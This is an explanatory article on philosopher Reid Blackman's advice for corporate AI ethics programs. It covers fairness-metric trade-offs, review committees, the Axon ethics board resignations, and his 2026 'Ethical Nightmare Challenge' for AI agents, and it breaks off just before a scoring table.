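# Reid Blackman on how companies should run AI ethics programs

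## What does Blackman mean by structure and content, and why does he say principles are not enough?

Reid Blackman is a philosopher who advises companies on the ethical risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He taught at Colgate University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Around the time of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, he began to think companies would pay for help with ethics. He left academia to found a consultancy, Virtue, and his book *Ethical Machines* came out in 2022. He has advised Amazon, the FBI and the Canadian government, according to *Unscripted with Reid Blackman* (Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz, 2026).

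Blackman writes about AI ethical risk, the chance that a company wrongs people by building, buying or using an AI system, with the reputational, regulatory and legal damage that may follow. By 2020, when he set out his approach in Harvard Business Review, governments, companies and academic groups had published dozens of lists of AI principles, most of them based on values such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Many firms had published their own list, called an AI ethics statement. Blackman argued that these lists changed very little inside the firms, and that a company also needs an AI ethical risk program, the policies, roles, procedures, training and oversight it uses to manage the risk.

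### Three risks that come with machine learning

*Ethical Machines* has a chapter each on bias, unexplainable outputs and loss of privacy. Blackman focuses on these because he thinks machine learning makes all three likely, whatever the product. As he explained on The Responsible Business Podcast's *Ethical Machines*, machine learning is software that learns by example. A lender feeds in records of past loans, and the software finds a mathematical pattern between applicants' details and repayment. Some patterns in such records are discriminatory, and a tool that reproduces them will also discriminate, though nobody at the lender intends it. Others are too complex for a person to follow, so the lender cannot explain a rejection (the "black box" problem). More examples generally make the software more accurate, so companies always have a reason to collect as much data about people as they can.

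How much an explanation matters depends on the use. Few people would mind if an app that picks out the owner's dog in photographs were a black box. An explanation matters more for a model that helps decide who gets a mortgage, because people can't judge whether the model's rules for turning applications into decisions are fair unless someone can state them. But high stakes don't always require an explanation. Blackman told Leavy (2022), in *Can Machines Be Ethical?*, that an investment adviser could ethically use an unexplainable model that beat human experts, provided the clients knew what they were agreeing to.

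He adds a fourth, open-ended group of risks specific to particular uses. He told the business-news site BRINK that the main ethical danger of a self-driving car is that it kills or maims pedestrians, and that the worry with facial recognition is surveillance.

### Structure and content

Blackman divides what a company does about AI ethics into content and structure. Content is what the company takes its ethical risks to be, and structure is how it identifies and mitigates them. For example, a hospital's decision never to let software rank patients by their ability to pay is part of its content. If the hospital then requires a named person to check every new model for that fault before doctors may use it, that requirement is part of its structure.

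In a passage on Goodreads' *Ethical Machines Quotes*, Blackman writes that an effective program includes both structure and content. He does not rank structure above content, though his advice on policies and committees can give that impression, and the book covers the three risks before governance. Andrei Rogobete, who reviewed it for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics (CEME), reads its thesis as saying that a company must understand the content before it can build a robust structure. On this reading, managers know a good deal about AI and about risk but little about ethics, and they try to build procedures around something they still find "squishy". The book's introduction, O'Reilly's *AI for Good Not Bad*, opens with a senior executive who used that word to explain to Blackman why he or she was doing so little about AI ethics.

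Others have made much the same distinction. The Atlantic Council (2021), a think tank, described writing principles as the easy first step and said the harder work was specifying what justice or privacy requires in a given context and building the capacity to act on it. Blackman adds a method of deriving structure from content. He works through a risk, finds a decision that somebody has to make, and asks who in the company is fit to make it. His first example is fairness.

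### Why someone has to choose a measure of fairness

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 60 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would. In both groups, the lender's tool approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 48 | 24 |
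| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Would default and get a loan | 8 | 14 |
| Approval rate | 56% | 38% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 63% |

If fairness means equal error rates, the tool is fair, because a reliable borrower has the same chance of a loan in either group. But the lender approves 56% of group A and only 38% of group B. More than a third of approved applicants in group B also default, compared with one in seven in group A.

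Adjusting the tool to fix one inequality creates another. To make approvals equally reliable while still lending to 24 good borrowers in group B, the lender would have to approve only 4 would-be defaulters there instead of 14. It would then approve about 6% of group B's would-be defaulters but 20% of group A's, so the error rates would no longer match. If the lender instead approved 56 people in each group, at least 26 of its loans in group B would go bad, because only 30 people there would repay.

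Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. In the terms of the loan example it reads

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

where *p* is the share of a group who would repay, *PPV* the share of approved applicants who do repay, *FNR* the share of good borrowers whom the lender turns away, and *FPR* the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. If *p* differs between two groups and *PPV* is the same for both (and short of perfect), *FPR* and *FNR* cannot both be equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for tools that produce probabilities. They asked that a given score mean the same probability in each group, that people who turn out positive (here, those who repay) have the same average score in each group, and that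 people who turn out negative do too. All of this holds at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Getting approximately there requires being approximately in one of those cases, and the theorem applies just as much to human judges.

This problem arose with COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Other researchers replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova showed how both findings could be true. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a score that meant roughly the same for each group had to produce different error rates. Among defendants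 who did not reoffend, the tool rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as high-risk.

The lender and the court can't settle which measure to adopt by doing more calculation. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a solution. Blackman's lesson, as reproduced on Goodreads, is that people with ethical, legal and business expertise must determine which of the mathematical measures, if any, suits the case. Legal experts could say whether the law requires equal rates across groups, as it does in some settings. Business experts could say what a default costs the company, and ethicists could weigh an unjust refusal against a loan that ruins the borrower. He thinks such expertise matters more for reducing bias than a diverse team or consultation with stakeholders, though he wants those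 as well.

The mathematics shows that somebody has to choose a measure, and that a data scientist who accepts whichever one the software reports has made an ethical decision, perhaps without noticing. It doesn't show who should choose. A regulator could fix the measure for all lenders, or applicants could have a say in it. Where no regulator has done so, someone in the company has to choose, and Blackman seems right that it shouldn't be whoever happens to be writing the code, because that person has no special knowledge of the law or of what borrowers are owed.

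### The case against principles

Fairness is also Blackman's favourite example of what is wrong with ethics statements. On Pondering AI's *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman*, he called most of them useless, and said he meant that literally. He argued that the statements of hundreds or thousands of organisations look alike because their writers get agreement by staying so general that no one could reasonably object. He said even the Ku Klux Klan would sign a paper in favour of fairness.

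But a value that everyone can endorse is compatible with opposite decisions. The lender could equalise error rates, approval rates or the reliability of approvals, and call any of these fairness. The statement doesn't help staff choose between them, so they choose as they would have without it.

In Blackman's view, companies have never lacked agreement on values. In *Take Action to Mitigate Ethical Risks*, Blackman and Ammanath assume readers agree that biased, unexplainable and privacy-violating AI is bad, and ask what a senior leader should do next. Blackman also thinks bad ethics statements give ethics a bad name, because a company that writes a vague one finds that it guides no one and decides that ethics itself is vague.

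Blackman still thinks a statement of values can be useful if it ties each value to things the company will always or never do. Employees learn nothing from "We value privacy" alone, but adding "so we will never sell customer data to a third party" rules out a transaction and implies a control, since somebody has to check where the data goes. Five values with five guardrails each would give a company 25 concrete things to put into practice. In his consulting, the statement came after a workshop where people learned the risks and before a comparison of the new standards with the company's existing governance. Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz reports that by 2026 he no longer started from values.

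Guardrails work best when the company can name the forbidden act in advance, which it can't do when choosing a fairness measure. A promise never to use a tool with unequal error rates would be concrete, but it would commit the lender to unequal approval rates in every product it sells. Blackman accepts that such grey areas exist and wants staff to recognise them and refer them to an ethics committee.

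In his 2020 article, "A Practical Guide to Building Ethical AI", Blackman rejected three approaches, one of which was principles. Another was the academic approach, which, according to Stephen Downes's short commentary of the same title, is not focused on business. Academic theories explain why bad things are bad, whereas a company needs to spot them. Blackman has since given the example of two executives who agree that discrimination against people of color is wrong, one on Aristotle's grounds and the other on Kant's. They can work on preventing it without deciding which philosopher was right.

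The "on-the-ground" approach leaves ethics to the engineers and product managers who raise concerns as they work, but they lack expertise in ethics. Blackman told Leavy that the decisions that create the risk are also scattered among data engineers, data scientists, product owners and executives, most of whom have no idea that their decisions have ethical effects. He instead proposed a company-wide program in seven steps.

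Wanting to keep the philosophy out is in some tension with wanting to bring ethical expertise in. Blackman deals with this by giving the ethicist a modest role. On Pondering AI, he said that an ethicist should help a group notice what is at stake and reason toward a decision, rather than act as a "moral priest" who pronounces on right and wrong.

### Does a code of ethics change what developers decide?

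The last step of the argument against principles, that they change nothing because they are too vague to guide a decision, is open to doubt. A vague statement of principles might still make people pause or give an employee grounds for refusing an order. Researchers can test whether it does.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, in an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked participants to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen group of 29 students and 49 professionals read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The other 34 students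 and 56 professionals read only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, most drawn from real questions on a programmers' forum, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 dilemmas, among students or professionals. In one dilemma, respondents chose between copying work data to a personal drive to continue at home and staying late at the office. Among professionals, 84% of those who had seen the code would stay late (41 of 49), the same share as among those who had not seen it (47 of 56).

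The result fits Blackman's view but supports it less strongly than it first appears to. The groups were small. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 52% of the students with the code and 35% of those without it chose the same option, and even that gap was not statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also measured what people said they would do rather than what they actually did. The control group read an ethics message too, of the vague kind that Blackman calls useless. Because every group read something about ethics, the experiment can't show that a vague message does nothing. It does suggest that replacing a vague message with a longer, more detailed one may not help much.

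McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code of ethics was present, and two that found no significant effect. Given those results, "useless" is too strong a word for such codes.

Nineteen students recognised that one dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that cheated emissions tests. None of them would have built the cheating software, and students who did not mention the scandal were significantly more willing to. A code of ethics was not associated with different answers. The Volkswagen finding is a side result and only suggestive, because students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who knew may have cared more about such things.

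Research on companies also supports Blackman. Ohio State University's *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?* draws on two years of interviews and surveys with AI ethics professionals. It reports that their work is less about mapping principles onto corporate actions than about setting up management structures and processes. This is evidence of where practitioners put their effort, but it doesn't show whether that effort prevents harm.

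### Is it still ethics?

Downes objected to the 2020 article for a different reason. He said a company could follow every step in it and end up with a way of managing risk in which ethics plays no real part. Perhaps businesses want that, he added, but then they should call it something else.

Blackman deliberately frames AI ethics in terms of risk. He distinguishes "AI for good", using AI to bring about social benefit, from "AI for not bad", pursuing the business's existing goals without wronging people, and wants companies to concentrate on the second. Projects for the social good tend to end up with the corporate social responsibility department, far from the people who design and sell products. Executives also hear "ethics" as a request to be do-gooders, whereas they already believe that risk needs managing and have risk officers and risk categories. Those reasons concern persuasion, but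 he also argues that avoiding wrongdoing morally comes before doing good, since helping old people across the street does not make up for abusing someone else.

So the ethics is supposed to lie in what counts as a risk, and Blackman is stricter about that than his vocabulary suggests. He dislikes the usual talk of AI "harms" because he cares about whether a company wrongs people. A person who fights off an attacker harms him without wronging him. A person who betrays a friend and is never found out has wronged the friend, even if the friend feels no harm.

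The undiscovered betrayal is also the best case for Downes, because a company that counts only lawsuits, fines and headlines has nothing to fear from a wrong that never comes to light. Blackman admitted to BRINK that some companies will take their chances and get away with it. He called that a foolish bet, and said that as an ethicist he thinks they should reduce the risks because people are getting hurt. That second reason has nothing to do with the company's exposure. So whether his program amounts to ethics depends on the content a company puts into it. If the company starts with the ways it could wrong people and treats bad publicity as a consequence, "risk" is just a word that executives are comfortable with. But Downes is right about a company that starts with the bad publicity, and adding structure won't change that.

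In *Book Report*, the technologist Emily Gorcenski (2023) welcomes Blackman's attack on empty ethics statements and grants that his framework of bias, explainability and privacy gives companies some constructive guidance, though she finds his analysis of privacy appallingly neoliberal. She also thinks he avoids telling companies that ethical conduct may sometimes cost them millions or billions, and she doubts that any code matters unless it can stop people from doing profitable wrongs. Her criticism about cost is a little unfair to the guardrails, since a company that will never sell customer data does give up revenue. Her doubt about enforcement is fair, because a company that writes its own guardrails can also remove them when they become expensive.

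In the CEME review, Rogobete questions how far a search for wrongs can clarify where a company stands, because people inside it will often disagree about what is wrong. Blackman replies that disagreement does not show there is no right answer. Jurors may disagree, each with decent reasons, about whether the butler did it, but he either did or didn't. They go over the evidence together and reach the most reasonable verdict they can, and Blackman thinks a company can treat a hard ethical case the same way. However, juries already have rules about who sits on them and how many votes make a verdict, while a company that takes his advice has to write its own.

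## What did he tell companies to build between 2020 and 2022?

Blackman had proposed many such rules before his book came out. "A Practical Guide to Building Ethical AI", which appeared in Harvard Business Review in October 2020, lists seven steps for building an AI ethical risk program. Two later articles, from April 2021 and the summer of 2022, describe the committee that decides hard cases.

### The seven steps

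Blackman filled in much of the detail in later interviews, and the account below draws on them.

1. Find existing bodies and rules that the program can use. A large company usually has a risk board or a compliance committee already, and a cross-functional team works out which of them could take on AI. On Pondering AI, Blackman described what happens otherwise. The risk department hears about the program late, finds that the data scientists are working to different rules from everyone else, and slams on the brakes.

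2. Write an ethical risk framework for the company's own industry. Senior leaders decide what is off the table, who will govern the program and which figures will show whether staff comply. Without such a framework, a company may grade itself on the wrong things. In MOSTLY AI's *AI ethics is science, not just philosophy*, a podcast interview from 2022, Blackman said that firms with a "responsible AI" program often fill it with cybersecurity and model reliability, score well on both, and leave the ethical risks where they were.

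3. Learn from health care, where professionals turned broad values into consent rules and review boards. This step is for executives who think ethics is too vague to put into practice.

4. Give product managers detailed guidance. A company may value explainability, but a product manager has to decide whether a particular model needs an explanation, and perhaps give up some accuracy to get one. Blackman told BRINK that the best-known technical tools, LIME and SHAP, only approximate how a black box works. Somebody still has to judge whether the approximation is good enough for a customer or a regulator, and without guidance each manager guesses.

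5. Train everyone who deals with AI, including staff in human resources (HR), marketing and purchasing. In SAP's *Giving AI a moral compass*, Blackman suggested that lawyers, risk managers or civil rights experts teach staff to "smell the ethical smoke" and know whom to alert. Untrained HR staff who buy a hiring tool from a start-up don't know to ask whether it discriminates.

6. Reward staff for finding risks. Executives change what counts toward raises, promotions and bonuses. Blackman's example of bad incentives is Wells Fargo, a bank that rewarded employees for the number of accounts they opened, so they opened phony ones.

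7. Monitor the product's effects and engage the people it affects. Product teams keep checking after launch because tests can miss a harm. Customers also need a way to report a bad decision, and in 2022 Blackman said he had yet to see an organisation do that well.

In his later consulting, Blackman put the standards before the review of existing governance, because a company can't tell what is missing until it knows its aims. He said most organisations skip that review and try to implement their principles straight away.

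### Who owns the program

Blackman wants one senior person to own the program, set its policies and track its progress. He told SAP that this should be the chief data officer or chief analytics officer, who already oversees the data scientists. The chief executive and the board answer for the brand, so they should champion the program. Risk, compliance, cybersecurity and legal staff should also take part, along with an ethicist.

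Putting the chief data officer in charge of the ethics program is a little awkward. Companies tend to judge chief data officers on how many useful models go into service, which gives them a reason to approve models. The bonus rules in step 6 therefore matter at least as much for the chief data officer as for their staff.

Alexandra Ebert, who interviewed Blackman for MOSTLY AI, doubted that one person could be an expert in privacy, fairness and explainability, and asked why an executive couldn't oversee a specialist in each. She is probably right about expertise, but her arrangement still puts one executive in charge, who mainly needs the authority to make the specialists work together.

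Product teams are the first line of defence against ethical risks. One of Blackman's clients had drafted a policy that made the owner of each model responsible for its ethical risks. The policy also required an owner for purchased models, but it didn't tell purchasing staff how to recognise that a product used machine learning or whom to send it to. The company could therefore start using an outside tool without checking it. Blackman doesn't mind whether a central team or each department checks purchases, as long as this suits how the company already works.

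At first, teams pass ethically unclear cases to the AI ethics committee, but Blackman expects the company to train teams to resolve more of these cases themselves over time.

### The committee

Blackman's April 2021 article, "If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board", proposes a board modeled on those that approve research on human subjects. *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, a summary by the engineering association IEEE, lists the members he had in mind. Engineers and product designers explain the technology and how it could affect users. Lawyers and security officers know the regulations and privacy standards. The board also includes an ethicist and an expert in the field where the company will use the system, such as a doctor for a hospital tool. At least one member comes from outside the company, for objectivity.

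Blackman compares the ethicist to a good lawyer, who spots problems faster than other people but leaves the decision to the client. He calls hiring an ethicist and doing nothing else "a recipe for disaster".

He returned to the subject with "Why You Need an AI Ethics Committee" in the July–August 2022 issue. Segalla and Rouziès (2023) wrote in *The Ethics of Managing People's Data* that their experience confirmed most of that article's main points. They add that the committee should have four to seven members and should approve every new project that uses data about people, however small. The full committee needn't meet each time. At the London School of Economics, a simple project may need only an online questionnaire and one board member, and can get an answer in less than a week.

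Blackman is less definite about which projects must go to the committee. In the 2022 interview he said it should decide "tough cases, or potentially" all cases. If it sees only the tough ones, someone has to recognise them first, and a hiring tool that discriminates by accident could look routine to the team building it. A short compulsory form for every project would catch more of these cases than waiting for staff to raise concerns, though a committee that reviews every project can become a bottleneck.

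Whatever goes to the committee should go early, preferably before research or development begins, when changes are easy to make. In the medical model, as IEEE describes it, a rejection is final and researchers must make any changes the board requires. A company can copy this or allow appeals. Blackman leaves the choice to the company but warns that a committee with more authority is likely to reduce risk more. A company that allows appeals also has to decide who hears them. In most firms that would be the chief executive or another senior executive, who could then overrule the committee.

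The committee also builds up what Blackman calls ethical case law. When a company drafts its AI ethics statement, people usually disagree about a few of the proposed guardrails. He has them set those aside and finish the statement. Senior leaders then decide the disputed cases and write down their reasons. If the committee later turns down a contract with a country because of how its government works, it can apply the same reasoning to the next government that asks. When a case has no precedent, the committee can invent similar cases to reason from.

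### A hiring tool from proposal to monitoring

Blackman told BRINK that every organisation should ask which ethical and business judgments it needs to make, who should make them, and at what point in a product's life. The table below shows one way to apply his advice, using an invented company.

A supermarket chain wants software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, so that recruiters can read the most promising applications first.

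| Stage | Document | Decision | Person accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | One-page description of the tool and the people it could wrong | Is it worth pursuing, and must the full committee review it? | Head of recruitment, as the tool's owner |
| Data | Record of where the data came from and what people agreed to | Are these records fit to learn from? | Lead data scientist |
| Testing | Test report with results for each group of applicants | Which fairness measure applies, and does the tool meet it? | Committee chair for the measure, lead data scientist for the results |
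| Purchase or launch | Signed approval, plus a vendor questionnaire if the chain buys the tool | Approve, change or reject? | Chief data officer, once the committee has cleared the tool |
| Monitoring | Log of scores, hires and complaints | Keep, retrain or withdraw? | Head of recruitment |

The head of recruitment's proposal goes to the full committee because the hiring tool affects who gets a job. The lead data scientist had planned to train it on ten years of the chain's hiring decisions. Store managers mostly chose men for night shifts in those years, so the tool would learn to favor men. She suggests using employees' later job performance instead, and the committee asks whether those employees agreed to that use of their records.

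Companies sometimes stop a project over this question. Segalla and Rouziès describe a French bank that found it could predict harassment from employees' emails. Senior managers shelved the project because employees had written the emails to communicate about work and would not have expected the bank to use them to detect wrongdoing.

In testing, the supermarket's tool puts 40% of men and 28% of women in its top band. The committee has to choose a fairness measure, and its lawyer warns that correcting the gap could also create a legal problem. Blackman gave SAP the example of a bank that wants its mortgage model to treat groups more fairly. To adjust the model, the bank may have to take race or gender into account, which anti-discrimination law forbids, but it may also be discriminating if it leaves the model alone. The supermarket's data scientist finds that the tool gives applicants lower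 scores for gaps in employment. She removes that input and the difference shrinks to three percentage points, which the committee accepts under the measure it chose.

If the chain buys the tool instead, the purchasing officer only has to send anything that uses machine learning to the data team before signing. The vendor then answers the same questions about data and testing, and the head of recruitment owns the tool just as if the chain had built it. Either way, recruiters read an application before they reject it. Similarly, Blackman says that when software flags an email as aggressive, HR has to read it in context before acting against anyone.

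Six months after launch, the log shows that applicants over 50 are scoring lower than they did in the tests. The head of recruitment takes the tool back to the committee, although her department is busy and the tool saves it time. Her annual review covers whether she reports such problems, so she has less reason to keep quiet.

### How far does the medical analogy carry over?

Blackman thinks medicine has done the best job of putting ethics into practice. In the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, US government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to observe how the disease developed. After the public outcry, regulators turned respect for patients into something researchers could check before starting a study, by requiring participants' informed consent and a review board's approval.

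Medicine still needed review boards after it got regulations, because the risks differ from one study to the next. If a single field needs case-by-case review, Blackman told MOSTLY AI, then AI surely does, since companies use it in everything from retail to space exploration.

Ebert would rather have the law specify outcomes. She had heard of firms that documented every ethical consideration and still couldn't say whether their product discriminated. Blackman replied that a ban on discriminatory outcomes does little until somebody decides which differences between groups are discriminatory. Both have a point, and her worry applies to his own program. A committee could follow every procedure and still approve a tool that treats people unfairly, and only monitoring would reveal it.

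Gorcenski, a former medical device researcher, accepts part of the comparison. She likens Blackman's trio of bias, explainability and privacy to the medical research principles of beneficence, justice and respect for persons. But medicine also has the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report, along with institutions that deal with researchers who violate them. She says this system is imperfect, but that technology has no practical equivalent.

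The way university boards work supports her. According to Segalla and Rouziès, researchers need a board's approval to get access to participants, research funds or permission to publish, so funders and journals outside the university help enforce the board's decisions. A product manager who ignores a company committee risks only whatever penalty the company imposes. Blackman can borrow medicine's methods, such as early review and the use of precedent, but a company can't supply the outside pressure. The methods may also need work, since Friesen, Douglas-Jones and colleagues, in *Governing AI-Driven Health Research*, recommend changes to review boards for AI studies even in medicine.

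Gorcenski says Blackman's book avoids the question of enforcement, but Blackman was more direct on Pondering AI in 2023. He said that self-regulation alone won't protect society from the worst of AI, because companies race to release products before their competitors, and that governments need more than token penalties. When Ebert suggested that an outside body might handle the most sensitive cases, Blackman called the idea "ideal".

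### Can a company ignore its own committee?

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. For several years the company often listened to it. Axon kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). The board spent more than a year considering a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would have used a drone only where it might spare them from firing a gun.

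A few weeks later, after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places. The board had never considered that use. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board "as our operating principles required". Nine members resigned within days.

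Fortune (2022) reported that Smith defended the drones by arguing that the only viable response to a mass shooter today is another person with a gun. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, he called it unfortunate that ethics board members had left before the company could address their technical questions.

Axon paused the project. That September it set up a new advisory council under one of its executive vice presidents, to look at a limited number of products a year. By September 2023 it had bought a drone maker and was again exploring armed drones, though it had none for sale.

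Axon's board differed from the committee Blackman recommends in that its members came from outside the company, where he asks for at least one outsider, and they could only advise. A veto probably wouldn't have helped much. The members had accepted that Axon could reject their advice, and they resigned after Smith bypassed the company's commitment to consult them. A chief executive who breaks that commitment could also break a rule giving the board a veto.

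Their independence had some effect because they could leave and say publicly why. The company then paused the project, which it had not done after their vote. Employees on an internal committee would risk their jobs. Segalla and Rouziès cite reports that Microsoft fired the whole ethics team for its Bing AI project because Google was close to releasing a rival product.

Blackman wants committee members to have "sufficient power" to reduce the risks they find. But he also told MOSTLY AI that an ethics statement can't make anyone comply with it, and that the only real obstacle to a working program is a lack of corporate will. If so, the committee is weakest when the company most wants to sell the product. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop".

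Without such a law, a company could make its committee harder to ignore by letting it publish its advice, as Axon once did. But the company can undo that too. When The Markup checked in 2023, the old board's reports appeared to be gone from Axon's website.

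## Why did he call that approach broken in 2026, and what does he propose instead?

Blackman has since given up much of this design. On the podcast People Managing People, he said his first book had "articulated and defended" what he now calls the standard approach, in which a company agrees on its values, the board approves a policy based on them, and staff follow procedures that put the policy into practice. He had spent eight years helping large organisations do this, and he now thinks it is "just broken". He still considers it reasonable for narrow AI, meaning software that does one job, such as scoring loan applications.

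### How his view changed

Blackman started talking about nightmares some years before he changed the design. In an appearance on the podcast The Road to Accountable AI after ChatGPT's release, he said clients worried more about cybersecurity and hallucinations, false statements that language models make up. But he thought "nothing has fundamentally changed" except people's awareness of the risks.

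In his 2023 Harvard Business Review article, "How to Avoid the Ethical Nightmares of Emerging Technology", Blackman told companies to identify the disasters that a technology could cause. The rest of his advice was familiar, with leaders still designing the program from the top. According to Chuck Gallagher's *The Ethical Maze of Modern Technology Lessons from Harvard Business Review* (2024), Blackman called for educating and aligning senior leaders, analysing gaps and feasibility, and then carrying out a strategic plan.

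By June 2025, Blackman was writing about AI agents. He defines an agent as a system, usually built around a language model, that has access to tools such as databases, email or other AI systems and chooses for itself which to use to reach a goal the user sets. In *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI* (2025), he argued that companies had built their risk programs mainly for narrow AI.

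According to IDM's *Companies Unprepared for Surge in Autonomous AI Systems*, the article set out five stages of complexity. A company at the first stage uses basic predictive tools. At the last, which Blackman calls "multi-model multi-agentic AI", its agents deal directly with one another and with other companies' agents. He had not yet met an organisation with the staff and resources for even the second stage. He advised companies to work out which stage they had reached and to build the skills for the next one before moving on.

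His book *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge* came out in April 2026. The challenge consists of three questions: what the organisation's ethical nightmares are, what resources it will use to avoid them, and how it will train people to use those resources. The 2025 article included much the same questions for company leaders, but in the book small teams throughout the company answer them.

### What agents add to the risk

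In a June 2026 interview on Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz, Blackman compared an agent to a commercial jet or a nuclear plant, a complex system of many parts, according to Pedowitz Group's write-up, *Why Is AI Governance Broken and What Replaces It*. People tend instead to picture an agent as a single entity, rather like a colleague.

In such a system, an error in one part can spread to others, which engineers call a cascading failure. Suppose a camping retailer's marketing agent invents a product feature and advertises a gas stove as safe to use inside a tent. A customer-service agent repeats the advertisement's claim to anyone who asks, and a purchasing agent orders more stoves as sales rise, although neither of these agents made anything up. Small errors also add up over a long task. If an agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each step right, it has only about an 82% chance of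 completing a 20-step task without error.

Other failures come from combining parts that are harmless separately. An agent with access to both a database of clients' financial records and an email server can send the records to the wrong person, which neither system could do alone.

Blackman also says advanced agents process too much data for any person to follow in real time. With earlier tools, companies relied on a "human in the loop", someone who reviews an output before anybody acts on it. For agents, they have to rely instead on testing before launch and automatic monitoring, and IDM reports that most don't have the systems for either.

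### Why he thinks the standard approach fails

Blackman's main complaint is that the standard approach is slow. A large company usually takes at least a year to pass an AI policy, some take two, and the fastest he has seen took nine months. His team can draft one in a couple of days, but then working groups, outside stakeholders, senior executives and lawyers all comment on it, and it must get onto the board's agenda. *AI Ethics Programs Are Failing* (Gallagher, 2026) retells a case from an essay Blackman wrote that year for Harvard Business Review. A Fortune 500 company spent nearly a year on a policy, which its board approved in May 2024. Less than six months later, OpenAI released a new kind of AI and the policy was out of date.

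After the board approves a policy, someone still has to explain it to each department and adapt it to each job, which can take years. Blackman's firm was doing this for a consumer goods company when AI agents arrived. The company's policy was perhaps the most robust that any of the firm's clients had passed. A legal executive there told him that the company wasn't on fire, but it felt as if everybody was holding a flamethrower.

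Delay damages some parts of a policy more than others. A hospital's rule that no software may rank patients by ability to pay applies just as well to an AI agent as to a scoring tool, but procedures for checking the software go out of date sooner because they depend on how it works.

Blackman also thinks that no fixed list of procedures can suit every agent, since agents differ in their users, their tools and the decisions they may make. He imagines a policy with 20 procedures, of which ten are relevant to a given agent and ten are pointless, while the agent needs another ten that aren't on the list. A team that complied perfectly would do only half of what it should. The numbers are hypothetical, but a checklist written for loan models would indeed leave out rules on which databases an agent may open.

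Blackman now says nearly every use of an agent is high-risk, so a central risk board would have to review nearly all of them and would be overwhelmed. He also doesn't think one executive can answer for all of a company's AI, because no one person understands all of it.

Blackman has also changed his mind about why programs stall. In 2022 he blamed a lack of corporate will. When clients kept running into obstacles, a colleague drew the same conclusion and told him that they didn't care about ethics. Blackman disagreed, because most of the people he dealt with wanted to do the right thing. At one bank, the head of AI innovation was building a program when the model risk department heard about it and claimed authority over it. Elsewhere, department heads refused to carry out policies the company had already passed.

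He first blamed this on the technology chiefs who led the programs. They had risen by managing technical teams, and nobody had taught them how to win over the heads of HR, operations or marketing. He considered training them to do it, but later decided the problem was the program itself, because it needed more agreement among executives than anyone could reasonably get.

Finally, he complains that values don't motivate anyone. He had earlier tried to fix vague values by turning them into procedures, such as a check for bias at each stage of a model's life cycle. But boards found procedures boring to discuss, whereas executives readily describe a disaster and want to prevent it.

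Only the complaints about checklists and committees depend on agents. Boards were already slow, departments fought over territory and procedures were dull when companies used only narrow AI, so the standard approach may have been weaker in 2022 than Blackman allows. A year's delay does less harm, though, when the technology changes slowly. He says he didn't know ChatGPT was coming, and first glimpsed agents in February 2024.

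### The three questions in use

A nightmare has to be specific enough for a team to act on. The book's description at the bookseller preigu calls them "vivid, concrete, plausible disaster scenarios". Blackman considers "data gets leaked" too abstract. His example is an agent that should email internal documents but sends a client's financial file to Brian Johnson instead of Barry Johnson. A team can prevent that, for instance by making the agent confirm the recipient or cutting off its access to client files.

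An Ethical Nightmare Challenge (ENC) team answers the three questions for one AI system, a department or the whole company. Gallagher says the team has five to eight people from different departments, including at least one technologist. For a hiring tool, Blackman would want people from HR and data science, and probably from legal, risk and compliance. If the company is buying the tool, he would ideally add someone from the vendor, since the vendor will have to put some of the safeguards in place.

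He proposes that the group follow a seven-step method, using a shared worksheet. The members identify nightmares, score each for likelihood and impact, and deal with the worst first. They decide what safeguards and training to provide, whether these reduce the risk enough to launch the system, and how to monitor it afterwards.

For the camping retailer's marketing agent, the ENC team might write down a nightmare in which the agent emails 200,000 customers that the stove is safe inside a closed tent, and a family dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. This could happen in several ways. The agent might copy the claim from a careless customer review, or the product database might have no information about indoor use, leaving the language model to guess. The table gives invented scores for the second pathway, on a scale from 1 to 5.

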